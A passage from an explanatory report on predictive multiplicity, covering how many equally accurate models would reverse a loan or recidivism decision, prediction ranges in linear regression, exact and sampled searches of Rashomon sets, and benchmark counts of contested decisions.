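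Whether a decision is robust therefore always depends on the model class. Linear models largely rule out exceptions for individuals, so a decision's robustness among them rests on the assumption that a good model must treat similar people alike in the way a linear model does. The bank can't use the error rate to justify that assumption and has to defend it on other grounds.

Real training may never produce the extreme models in such arguments. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared the disagreement among trained forecasting models with the largest disagreement that theory permits at a single starting point of a forecast. For the magnitude, step-to-step change and volatility of the forecasts, the trained models reached at most 6.8 percent of that maximum. Disagreement was still extremely large at some individual starting points.

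### What share of all possible good models would reverse a decision

Even when everyone's decision is contested, the share of models that disagree with the decision may be much larger for some people than for others. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) calculate this share for what they call the largest possible Rashomon set. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no answers for N people, so there are 2^N possible models. Their reference model uses the true probability p that a person with given features will repay, and predicts the more likely outcome.

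Reversing a prediction adds little to the expected error rate if the probability of the outcome is close to 50 percent. For a person with a 90 percent chance of repaying, the reference model is right with probability 0.9 and a model with the opposite answer is right with probability 0.1, so the reversal adds 0.8/N. For a 60 percent chance it adds 0.2/N, and for a 50 percent chance it adds nothing. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two probabilities the person's weight, w = |2p − 1|, where p is the chance of repaying. A model belongs to the set if the weights of all the people whose predictions it reverses add up to no more than Nε.

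They prove that, as N grows, the share of models in the set that reverse the answer for a person with weight w approaches

q(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(C·w))

The constant C is set so that the average loss added by the reversals, w × q(w) averaged over everyone, equals the tolerance ε. Its value therefore also depends on how the weights are distributed in the population. The share q(w) never exceeds one half, so the reference model is always on the majority side and q(w) is also the person's conflict ratio.

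The table applies the formula to a population whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| True chance of repaying | Weight | Share reversing, ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 percent | 0.2 | 0.3% | 14% | 22% |
| 70 percent | 0.4 | under 0.01% | 3% | 7% |
| 90 percent | 0.8 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In a large population, all of these decisions are contested at all three tolerances. But at the smallest tolerance almost no model reverses the decision for someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying, while at the largest about one model in 14 does. At the largest tolerance, more than a negligible share of models therefore reverse decisions for people whose outcomes are fairly predictable, as well as for borderline cases.

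Dai and colleagues applied the formula to three real datasets, using logistic regression to estimate the true probabilities. At a tolerance of 0.02, the average model reversed 12 percent of predictions in a German credit dataset, 7 percent in an income dataset and 5 percent in a health dataset. These averages are well above the tolerance because many reversals barely increase the error. Although the German data had the most reversals on average, the prediction for a person with a given true probability is much less likely to be reversed there than in the other two datasets at the same tolerance. This is because a population with more borderline cases has a larger C in the formula, and reversals of those cases use up more of the tolerance.

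Groups with more borderline cases face more reversals. In the German data, at a tolerance of 0.004, the average share of predictions reversed was 6.2 percent for women and 5.1 percent for men. The model that removed the difference in approval rates between the two groups had a much larger gap, reversing 11.6 percent of predictions for women and 3.3 percent for men. A bank that chooses a model for its fairness may therefore reverse decisions for different people than a bank that picks a good model at random.

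The theorem assumes a large population, weights that vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, and a tolerance below half the average weight. Dai and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for their three datasets. A greater difficulty is that many models in the set could never result from ordinary training. For 1,000 people with evenly spread weights and a tolerance of 0.02, their formula gives a set of roughly 10^111 models. They also prove that in a large population the average model in the set is less accurate than the reference by almost the full tolerance, ε, and that a random draw nearly always yields such a model. If a bank instead searches a limited class for its most accurate model, its applicants' conflict ratios may not match these figures.

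### Linear regression, where the range has a formula

In least-squares regression, a model is a list of coefficients θ, and it gives a person with features x the score θ′x, the sum of the features times their coefficients. The loss is the average squared gap between score and outcome, with 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. Let θ̂ be the best-fitting coefficients and X the table of everyone's features, with one row per person. If a rival model has coefficients θ̂ + d, its loss is

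L(θ̂ + d) = L(θ̂) + d′Ad, where A = X′X/n

There is no linear term in d because the slope of the loss is zero at the best fit. The Rashomon set consists of all d for which d′Ad ≤ ε, which is an ellipsoid centred on the best fit. Semenova and colleagues prove this for least squares and for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients.

The rival's score for a person differs from the fitted score by d′x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of d′x inside the ellipsoid is the square root of ε x′A⁻¹x, and one model on the boundary reaches it. The person's prediction range is therefore

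V(x) = θ̂′x ± √(ε x′A⁻¹x)

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, prove a general version, which reduces to this one for squared loss.

Suppose the model uses a constant, which is 1 for everyone, and one feature, such as income. The feature is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then A is the identity matrix, and x′A⁻¹x is the sum of the squared entries of x. Suppose also that the best-fitting line is flat at 0.62, the threshold is 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.01, about 4 percent of the best model's loss. An applicant with average income has x = (1, 0), and one whose income is two standard deviations above average has x = (1, 2).

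| Applicant | Fitted score | x′A⁻¹x | Half-width | Prediction range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, (1, 0) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.52 to 0.72 | Robust |
| Unusual, (1, 2) | 0.62 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.40 to 0.84 | Contested |

Both applicants have the same score, so they are equally far from the threshold. Within the tolerance, a rival line can slope up or down by as much as 0.1 per standard deviation of income. The slope doesn't change the score of the applicant with average income, but it moves the other applicant's score by twice the slope.

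Setting the half-width in the formula to 0.12, the distance from the threshold, gives the reversal tolerance ε = 0.12²/(x′A⁻¹x). The tolerance is 0.0144 for the typical applicant and 0.0029 for the unusual one.

A person can have an unusual combination of ordinary features. Suppose income and rent are both rescaled in this way and have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both fits the general pattern, and her half-width at the same tolerance is 0.14. For an applicant with the same income but rent one standard deviation below average, it is 0.46. The records contain few people like the second applicant, so good models can differ widely about him without losing much accuracy. If he has a feature that nobody in the records has, A has no inverse and his range is unlimited. A penalty on large coefficients makes the range finite, but its width then depends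 partly on the penalty the developer chose.

Neural networks can show a similar pattern. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) trained 200 small networks on artificial data, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3 percent. Their validation accuracies were all between 93.3 and 93.6 percent, but their predictions differed more in regions with less data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, also using artificial data, found that conflicting predictions were more common for people who were both outliers and close to the boundary between the classes. In the regression formula, x′A⁻¹x measures how much of an outlier a person is, and the distance from the score to the threshold measures how close they are to the boundary.

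For other losses, the ellipsoid only approximates the Rashomon set. Turbal and colleagues construct it for logistic regression from the curvature of the loss at the best fit. For a neural network, they vary only the last layer. They look for the smallest change in a rejected applicant's features that would bring her score above the threshold under every model in the ellipsoid. The guarantee covers only the ellipsoid, so a good model outside it could still score her below the threshold.

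### When the range is a confidence interval

Statisticians already have an interval for a regression score. If outcomes scatter around a true line with variance σ², the usual confidence interval for the true line's value at x is

θ̂′x ± z σ √(x′A⁻¹x / n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. This is identical to the prediction range at a tolerance of ε = z²σ²/n. Deville (2024), in *Profile Likelihood via Optimisation and Differential Equations*, derives the textbook interval in this way, by finding the highest and lowest prediction among all coefficients that fit the data well enough.

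In the flat-line example, σ² is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. For the unusual applicant, the table compares the confidence interval with the range at a fixed tolerance of 0.01.

| Past borrowers | Tolerance matching a 95 percent interval | Half-width at that tolerance | Half-width at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.067 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000091 | 0.0067 | 0.22 |

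With 100 borrowers, the two are nearly the same, and the decision is contested at either tolerance. With 1,000, the confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.69, so the decision is robust at the matching tolerance. At the fixed tolerance, it stays contested no matter how many borrowers the bank adds.

The shrinking tolerance reflects what the bank does not yet know about the best line, while the fixed one reflects how much accuracy the bank is willing to give up, however much data it has. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Coker, Rudin and King (2021) defined "tethered hacking intervals" for the second purpose, to give the range of a result over all the models that a reasonable scientist might have chosen. A bank that reports a contested decision should state which purpose its tolerance serves, because an applicant can ask for more data in the first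 case but can only question the choice of model in the second.

The matching tolerance gives 95 percent confidence for one applicant at a time. Marx and colleagues' rule for choosing ε would suggest that the whole Rashomon set should contain the true line with 95 percent probability, which requires a larger tolerance. With two coefficients, the set at the matching tolerance contains the true line only about 85 percent of the time. Deville gives the correction, which replaces z² with a value from the chi-squared distribution for the number of coefficients. With 20 coefficients, the tolerance becomes about eight times as large and every range almost three times as wide. These ranges hold for all applicants at once, but they are wider than necessary for any single applicant.

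### What the range does and does not limit

Suppose the Rashomon set contains the best model of the class, the one with the lowest loss in the whole population. That model's score for an applicant then lies within her prediction range. The deployed score differs from it by at most the distance to the farther end of the range, which is 0.22 for the unusual applicant. If her decision is robust, the best model would have made the same decision. These guarantees cover only the best model's score and decision, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that the set contains that model.

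The spread of predictions does not measure chance in the outcome. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 62 percent has a 38 percent chance of defaulting, even if every good model scores her at exactly 0.62.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a badly chosen class of models. Suppose a developer fits a least-squares line to the 100 people in the earlier example with four profiles, coding the labels as 1 and 0. The best fit gives everybody a score of 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.001, each person's range runs only from about 0.45 to 0.55, although the true label is always 0 or 1. The linear models agree closely because none of them can represent the true pattern.

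Distorted labels have a similar effect. In the COMPAS data, the label records a new arrest, but people can be arrested without reoffending or reoffend without being arrested. Singh and Castillo point out that arrest rates are often unequal across demographic groups. Models trained on these labels may therefore all rate one group as riskier, and their agreement would not reveal the problem.

### Other measures of uncertainty

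A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every model, set before seeing the data and called the prior, then raises the probability of models that fit the data well. In the regression example, with a flat prior and a known σ, the 95 percent Bayesian interval for an applicant's score is the same as the confidence interval. With 1,000 borrowers, a line whose loss is 0.01 above the best has less than a billionth of the best line's probability density, so it has almost no influence on the Bayesian interval. In a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.01, that line counts as much as any other member. Marx and colleagues give a related warning that counting conflicts among models sampled from a Bayesian analysis may understate multiplicity, because the sample will not contain all the competing models.

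Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes, such as "repays" alone or "repays or defaults", that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. To apply it to an existing model, a bank sets aside some past borrowers and notes the probability that the model gave to each one's actual outcome. Suppose this probability was at least 0.30 for 90 percent of them. For a new applicant, the bank lists every outcome to which the model gives at least 0.30. An applicant with a 0.95 probability of repaying gets only "repays", and one with a 0.62 probability gets both outcomes.

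If new applicants resemble the borrowers set aside, about 90 percent of them will have their actual outcome on their list. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists. The 90 percent is an average over all applicants, so the rate may be lower for some kinds of applicant. The list also accounts for chance in the outcome, which the prediction range leaves out. If all good models score someone at 0.62, her range is a single point, but her list still has both outcomes on it.

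Recent work connects conformal prediction with disagreement between models. Split conformal prediction, the method above, keeps the model fixed. Full conformal prediction refits the model for each possible outcome of the new applicant, as if that outcome were already in the records. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference in size between the two methods' lists is directly connected to the Bayesian variance of the prediction. Part of the difference comes from the extra training data that full conformal prediction can use. The rest reflects how easily refitting shifts the model towards each possible outcome for that applicant, and this part shrinks as the data grow.

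In least squares, the quantity that sets the range of predictions for an applicant also determines how much her score changes when she is added to the records. Her score moves towards her outcome by a fraction h/(1 + h) of the gap between them, where h = x′A⁻¹x/n. With 1,000 borrowers, this fraction is about 0.1 percent for the typical applicant and 0.5 percent for the unusual one.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) starts from a set of plausible probabilities for each person instead of a single score. It compares a method that uses the whole set with one that first merges the set into a single distribution. Merging produced shorter lists of outcomes, but in a substantial fraction of cases it missed the intended coverage for particular inputs. The scores in a Rashomon set could serve as this set of probabilities, but only if they include the true probability.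 They may not if the model class is wrong or the labels are distorted.

Many researchers divide uncertainty into a reducible part, which more data could remove, and an irreducible part, which comes from chance in the outcomes. They call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Brunet and colleagues use a standard formula for the division, based on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is:

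reducible part = entropy of the average score − average entropy of the individual scores

If two models score an applicant at 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each score alone has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the reducible part is the remaining 0.28 bits. If both models score her at 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is irreducible. Rashomon capacity for the scores 0.2 and 0.8 was also 0.28 bits before conversion to its final scale. Capacity is the largest reducible part that any weighting of the models can produce.

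In their review of the field, Ganesh and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which averages over all possible models in the class, from multiplicity, which counts only those in the Rashomon set. The word "reducible" also fits multiplicity less well, because at a fixed tolerance the unusual applicant's range stays at 0.40 to 0.84 even with 100,000 borrowers in the records. Only a smaller tolerance or a narrower class of models would shrink it.

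## Finding the good models by exact search or by sampling

In least-squares regression, a formula gives the range of the good models' predictions for an applicant. For most other model classes, the bank has to search for the good models. An exact search accounts for every model in the class, usually by proving that it can skip large groups of them, so it can establish that a decision is robust. Sampling collects only some of the good models. If one of them reverses a decision, the decision is contested, but if none does, a good model outside the sample still might. Exact methods exist for a few simple classes, including linear classifiers and small decision trees, but researchers have to use sampling for neural networks.

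### Searching all linear classifiers

To find an applicant's reversal tolerance, a researcher needs the most accurate classifier that gives her the opposite decision. Marx and colleagues find it with integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the classifier's weights and, for each person i in the records, an indicator lᵢ that is 1 if the classifier is wrong about that person and 0 if it is right. Let yᵢ be +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted, and let sᵢ be the classifier's score, with a positive score leading to a loan. For an applicant whom the reference model refuses, the program is

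minimise l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ

subject to M·lᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢsᵢ for every person i, and s ≥ γ for the applicant

Here γ is a small positive number, such as 0.0001, and M is a large one. If a borrower's score is on the correct side of zero by at least γ, the right-hand side of the constraint is zero or negative, and lᵢ can be 0. Otherwise the right-hand side is positive and lᵢ has to be 1. The last constraint forces the classifier to approve the applicant. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change any decision, so Marx and colleagues require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. This limits how large a score can get, and therefore how large M has to be.

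There are 2ⁿ combinations of right and wrong answers, too many to try, so solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets the indicators take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the number of errors any classifier can make. It then picks one borrower, splits the problem into the case where the classifier is right about him and the case where it is wrong, and repeats this within each case. If the lower bound for a case is no better than the number of errors made by a classifier the solver already has, it drops that case. When no cases remain, the best classifier it has found is provably optimal.

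A solver that runs out of time still gives useful limits on an applicant's reversal tolerance. Suppose the reference model has an error rate of 20 percent. The solver has found a classifier that approves the applicant with 20.9 percent error, and has proved that no classifier can approve her with less than 20.3 percent. Her reversal tolerance is then between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points. Her refusal is contested at a tolerance of one point and robust at 0.2 points, but at 0.5 points it could be either.

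Computing discrepancy requires one program for each tolerance. Each program minimises the number of people on whom a classifier agrees with the reference model, subject to a limit on the classifier's error rate. Computing ambiguity requires one program for each person, so Marx and colleagues started each search from the best suitable classifier they had found for earlier people. They allowed up to six hours per dataset for each measure.

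### Listing every good decision tree

The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for trees with at most four questions in a row about only 20 yes-or-no features. Only a tiny fraction of these trees are good. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first method for listing all the good ones.

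In TreeFARMS, a tree's loss is its error rate plus a fixed penalty λ for each leaf, an end point where the tree gives its answer. With 1,000 borrowers and λ at 0.01, each leaf adds as much to the loss as ten mistakes, so a tree with 180 mistakes and four leaves has a loss equivalent to 220 mistakes. TreeFARMS sets the tolerance as a fraction of the lowest loss. If the lowest loss is equivalent to 220 mistakes and the tolerance is 5 percent, the limit is equivalent to 231 mistakes.

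TreeFARMS first finds the best tree, which sets the limit. It then builds trees question by question and works out the lowest cost that each unfinished tree could still reach. Suppose an unfinished tree has five leaves, and the leaves that TreeFARMS will not split further contain 150 mistakes, so its cost is already 200. Some borrowers in the other leaves have identical features but different outcomes, so no further question can separate them. If this makes at least 35 more mistakes unavoidable, the final cost will be at least 235, which is above the limit. TreeFARMS can then discard the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it without losing any good trees.

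A Rashomon set can be too large to hold in memory as a full list. On the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15 percent, it contains about 10¹² trees. These trees have relatively few distinct objective values, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees with the same value and records which groups combine into good trees. It can also draw trees uniformly at random from this structure without listing them all.

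*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lists trees in order of size-penalised loss, starting with the best. For each possible question, the method keeps sorted lists of the subtrees that could follow a "yes" and a "no". If the two lowest losses are 100 and 104 on one side and 120 and 123 on the other, the best combination has a loss of 220. The next best replaces one subtree with the next on its list, which gives 224 or 223, so the method picks 223. A user who stops early has the complete Rashomon set for a smaller tolerance. The order also helps when studying a single applicant, because the first tree on the list that reverses her decision gives her reversal tolerance, measured in the same loss.

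SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS in experiments by Arslan and colleagues, but it can still take many hours when there are hundreds of features. PRAXIS, introduced by Heile and colleagues in June 2026, is much faster because it does not guarantee finding every good tree. For each possible question, it quickly builds one reasonable subtree on each side and adds up their losses. If the total exceeds the limit, PRAXIS drops the question.

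TreeFARMS drops a question only if even the best conceivable subtrees would push the tree's total loss over the limit. PRAXIS bases this decision on subtrees it has built quickly, which may not be the best. With a limit of 231, it drops a question whose quick subtrees have losses of 120 and 118, a total of 238, even if a longer search would have found subtrees with losses of 112 and 115 and so a good tree with a total of 227. To miss fewer good trees, PRAXIS revises its limits as it searches. If the quick subtree on the right has a loss of 120, the limit on the left is 111. If the search on the left then finds a subtree with a loss of 96, the limit on the right becomes 135, and finding a better subtree there can in turn raise the limit on the left.

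Heile and colleagues compared the three methods on trees with at most five questions in a row, with λ at 0.02 and a tolerance of 3 percent. The table gives running time and peak memory for some of their datasets.

| Dataset | People or cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB |
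| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | Did not finish | 18 hours, 14 GB | 26 s, 0.25 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | Did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | Did not finish | Did not finish | 40 min, 22 GB |

"Did not finish" means the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. SORTeD usually did better than TreeFARMS, but not on every dataset; diabetes is one exception.

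Heile and colleagues compared the trees PRAXIS found with the exact set of good trees on 22 datasets, using five resampled versions of each. With λ at 0.02, PRAXIS found every good tree on 20 datasets and averaged at least 99.4 percent on the other two. With λ at 0.005, which allows larger trees, it found every good tree on 14 datasets and averaged at least 98.4 percent on the rest. This comparison is possible only when an exact method can finish, so it does not cover the hardest problems.

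Heile and colleagues conclude that the missing trees are unlikely to change the results of later analyses. That is reasonable for a conflict ratio, which hardly changes if 1 percent of the trees are absent. But a decision may look robust only because the one tree that reverses it is missing. Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit, so it can prove that a decision is contested. A bank that needs proof of robustness still has to use TreeFARMS or SORTeD.

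All three methods need yes-or-no features. A developer has to turn income into questions such as "Is it above 30,000?", and the results cover only trees that use the chosen cut-offs. The penalty on leaves also affects which trees count as equally good. With λ set to 0.02, an extra leaf has to correct the predictions for about 2 percent of the people in the records to offset its penalty.

### Collecting models when the class is too large to search

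The most widely applicable method is to train many models, measure their loss on the same data, and keep those whose loss is within the tolerance. To produce different models, the developer can vary the random seed, which affects a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the records. They can also vary settings such as the maximum depth of a tree, or train each model on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the records. A model trained on a bootstrap sample belongs to the Rashomon set only if its loss is within the tolerance on the data that define the set.

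Training a large network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. Adversarial weight perturbation instead starts from one trained network and adjusts its weights to push a particular person's score towards each possible outcome, as far as the limit on the loss allows. Because it targets one person, it is better suited to finding that person's prediction range than random retraining, but the developer has to repeat it for each person of interest. It may also miss good networks whose weights are very different from the starting network's.

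*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that needs only one trained network. Dropout normally means randomly switching off neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Here the developer applies it after training, either by setting random weights to zero or by multiplying each weight by a random number close to 1. Each draw produces a slightly different network. The paper reports that this estimated multiplicity better than the baseline methods and was 20 to 5,000 times faster.

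The amount of dropout has to fit the tolerance. Earlier researchers had used dropout at prediction time to measure uncertainty, but they kept all the resulting networks, including inaccurate ones, which overstates the disagreement among good models. For a linear model with squared loss, the paper calculates how much loss dropout adds on average. If every feature has an average square of 1 and the developer sets each weight to zero with probability p, the added loss is

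p(1 − p) × (sum of the squared weights)

compared with a model whose weights are all multiplied by 1 − p. With ten weights of 0.1 each, the squares add up to 0.1. A dropout rate of 10 percent then adds 0.009 and a rate of 20 percent adds 0.016, so at a tolerance of 0.01 only the lower rate stays within the limit on average. Individual draws vary around that average, and the developer should check the loss of each one.

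### How much of the conflict a sample finds

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. Xin and colleagues also fitted trees to many subsets of the data with three standard algorithms, which gave about 20,000 distinct trees. Sampling from a Bayesian model gave only 488. Most of the trees from these methods were not in the Rashomon set. A sample can therefore miss almost the whole set, but it may still find most of the contested decisions, because many trees give nearly the same answers.

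Frohnapfel and colleagues compared sampling with exact search on COMPAS data with 12 yes-or-no features. To sample trees, they varied the settings and trained each tree on a bootstrap sample one fifth the size of the training data. Ambiguity was 48 percent across 500 good trees sampled this way, and 52 percent across the more than two million good trees found by TreeFARMS, the exact search. The 500 trees were therefore enough to identify about 92 percent of the people whose decisions were contested.

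The tolerance in this test was 0.05 on a size-penalised score, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The best tree had three leaves and classified 65.4 percent of people correctly. To be in the Rashomon set, another three-leaf tree needed at least 60.4 percent accuracy, and a six-leaf tree needed at least 63.4 percent. The COMPAS result therefore concerns very small trees and a fairly generous tolerance.

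Sampling worked much less well for Marx and colleagues, who used linear classifiers on data from the same source. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions, varying only the type and strength of the penalty on large weights, and found an ambiguity of 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. Integer programming at a tolerance of one percentage point gave 44 and 17 percent. Their sample was more than twice as large as that of Frohnapfel and colleagues, but it revealed less than a quarter of the contested decisions that integer programming found. All of its models were fitted to the same records and minimised a smooth loss, so they covered only a narrow part of the class. The two studies also differ in model class and tolerance, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap resampling the records would have closed.

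Frohnapfel and colleagues examined the effect of resampling separately. In the experiment on artificial data described earlier, trees trained on one fixed sample missed much of the conflict in the mixed region. Trees trained on bootstrap samples of only 800 points revealed most of it. They revealed noticeably less than trees trained on fresh data did only when the level of conflict was high.

The employment survey experiment used 253 trees for each way of varying the data. Leaving out one of the 13 features for each tree worked less well than resampling or adding noise. Training each tree on 2,800 or 4,200 people drawn with replacement from a fixed sample of 7,000 was better for finding people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than training each tree on 7,000 new people. Nobody knows the true conflict ratios in the survey, so this comparison shows only which methods find more conflict.

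Both experiments used a wide tolerance of 0.1. In the survey, the reference model was correct for 77.6 percent of people, so a model with 67.6 percent accuracy still counted as equally good, even though it made about 45 percent more mistakes. This tolerance may favour bootstrapping, because models trained on less data tend to be less accurate and a stricter limit would exclude more of them. But Frohnapfel and colleagues repeated the survey comparison with boosted trees and neural networks at a tolerance of 0.02, and bootstrapping again revealed more conflict. It also did so in nearly all cases in further tests with five model classes and a range of datasets.

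These samples were less reliable for conflict ratios than for ambiguity. The share of people above a given conflict ratio was higher with the trained models than with the full set of trees in the COMPAS and student dropout data, and tended to be lower in a European survey. TreeFARMS gives every good tree equal weight, while training produces some trees much more often than others. Frohnapfel and colleagues see this as partly an advantage of retraining, because it favours models a developer might actually deploy.

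### Variety matters more than the number of models

*Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) shows how the choice of candidate models affects the result. Biologists measure gene activity in individual cells and use algorithms to predict each cell's fate, the type of cell it will become. They rarely observe the true fate, so Bhupatiraju could not define good models by their prediction errors. Instead, he held back some of the genes and checked how smoothly their activity changed along the order in which a model had arranged the cells. A model counted as good unless a statistical test showed it to be worse than the reference by more than a small margin, which he based on the variation between random seeds.

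Twenty-four versions of one algorithm, each with a single setting changed, assigned conflicting fates to 3.8 percent of 6,000 immune cells from mouse spinal cords. Twelve versions of a second algorithm disagreed on 20.0 percent. The number of models cannot explain the difference, since the smaller group disagreed on more cells. When Bhupatiraju drew 24 models from both algorithms together, they disagreed on 17.3 percent. With only eight models, the share ranged from 0.7 to 20.3 percent depending on which eight he drew.

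Variety can also come from changing the settings of a single algorithm. Changing two settings of the first algorithm at once raised the figure to 52.6 percent, after he had removed versions that gave most cells no clear prediction. Some of the conflict from the second algorithm may be noise, because on these cells its predictions changed far more than the first algorithm's when only the random seed changed. A prediction that depends on the seed is still arbitrary for a cell or a loan applicant, but a developer could reduce that kind of conflict by making the algorithm more stable, without choosing between different ways of analysing the data.

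Bhupatiraju also tested whether the least favourable model in the set can identify wrong predictions. For each cell, he took the smallest lead that any good model gave the reference model's prediction over the alternative. In simulated data with known fates, this measure ranked a wrongly classified cell as less certain than a correctly classified one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for the reference model's own lead. As the set became more varied, the smallest lead increasingly depended on whichever model was most extreme.

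The ends of a prediction range are also extreme values. They show whether an equally good model would decide differently, but they may be a poor guide to how likely the decision is to be wrong. Still, among real blood cells whose descendants' fates researchers had observed, predictions were wrong more often when good models disagreed (27.7 percent of cells) than when they agreed (11.3 percent).

### Redrawing the outcomes

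Bootstrapping changes which borrowers are in the training data but keeps each borrower's recorded outcome. Observational multiplicity comes from the chance in those outcomes. To imitate it, a developer can keep all the borrowers, draw a new outcome for each from an estimated probability of repayment, and retrain the model. George and colleagues (2025) use the term "regret" for how much a person's prediction could change if the training labels were different.

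Some of the retrained models may fit the actual records poorly. A developer who wants to sample the Rashomon set has to discard them, but they still count towards observational multiplicity. Errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the simulated datasets. If the first model underestimates a group of borrowers' chance of repaying, every simulated dataset will contain too many defaults in that group.

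### What a sample can certify

Suppose 5 percent of the models that a sampling procedure produces would reverse the decision about an applicant. Each independent draw has a 95 percent chance of missing them, so ten draws have about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none. It takes 59 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

The same calculation gives an upper limit when no model in the sample dissents. If the true share of dissenting models is d, the chance that n draws contain none of them is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of d at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

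d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Models drawn | Chance of missing a 5 percent dissent | Chance of missing a 1 percent dissent | Upper limit if none dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 500 | Almost zero | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

Only models that pass the tolerance count towards n. If a bank trains 500 models and 100 of them are good enough, the limit is 3 percent rather than 0.6 percent. The 95 percent applies to each applicant separately. If a bank uses the same 59 good models for 1,000 applicants, and 5 percent of all good models would reverse each applicant's decision, it should expect to find no reversal for about 49 applicants.

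More importantly, the limit applies to the models that the procedure tends to produce, not to the whole Rashomon set. Suppose all 10,000 trees trained on the one fixed sample of artificial data had met the tolerance and agreed about a point in the mixed region. The upper limit would be 0.03 percent, even though trees trained on fresh samples would split about evenly there. Drawing more models from the same procedure would lower the limit without correcting the mistake.

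The limit does apply to the whole set if every good model is equally likely to be drawn, as with random draws from a set that TreeFARMS has stored. Even then, a small share can be many models. If 1,000 trees drawn from the 10¹² good COMPAS trees all agree about a person, up to 0.3 percent of the set, or three billion trees, may still disagree.

A prediction range from a sample of models can only understate the true range. After n independent draws, the chance that the next prediction falls outside the range found so far is at most 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 predictions is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. This bound is 18 percent after ten draws and 2 percent after 100. It applies only to the next draw from the same procedure, and an unusual but equally good model could give a prediction far outside the range.

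A bank can start with a sample of good models. If any of them reverses a person's decision, that decision is contested, and further search cannot change that. For everyone else, the bank can search directly for a good model that gives the opposite decision. It can use integer programming for linear classifiers, or a full list of good trees for small decision trees. For neural networks, it can perturb the weights to try to push each person's score across the threshold, but a failed attempt does not prove that the decision is robust.

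## Benchmark experiments on how many people are affected

Researchers have used these searches to count contested decisions in public datasets. Their figures range from a few percent of people to nearly everyone. The spread comes partly from the data and partly from the tolerance, the loss and the way each team searched for good models.

### Exact counts for recidivism prediction

Marx and colleagues made the first exact measurements in 2020. They built eight datasets from three US sources: ProPublica's COMPAS records, a government study of felony defendants in large urban counties, and another of prisoners released in 1994. The smallest has 5,380 records and the largest 114,522. In seven of them the outcome is some kind of new arrest, and in the eighth it is failure to appear in court. Marx and colleagues duplicated records with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common.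 They then found the linear classifier with the lowest error rate on 80 percent of the records and used it as the reference model.

For predictions of new arrests in the COMPAS data, at a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. Switching to one particular competing model would therefore change 17 percent of the predictions.

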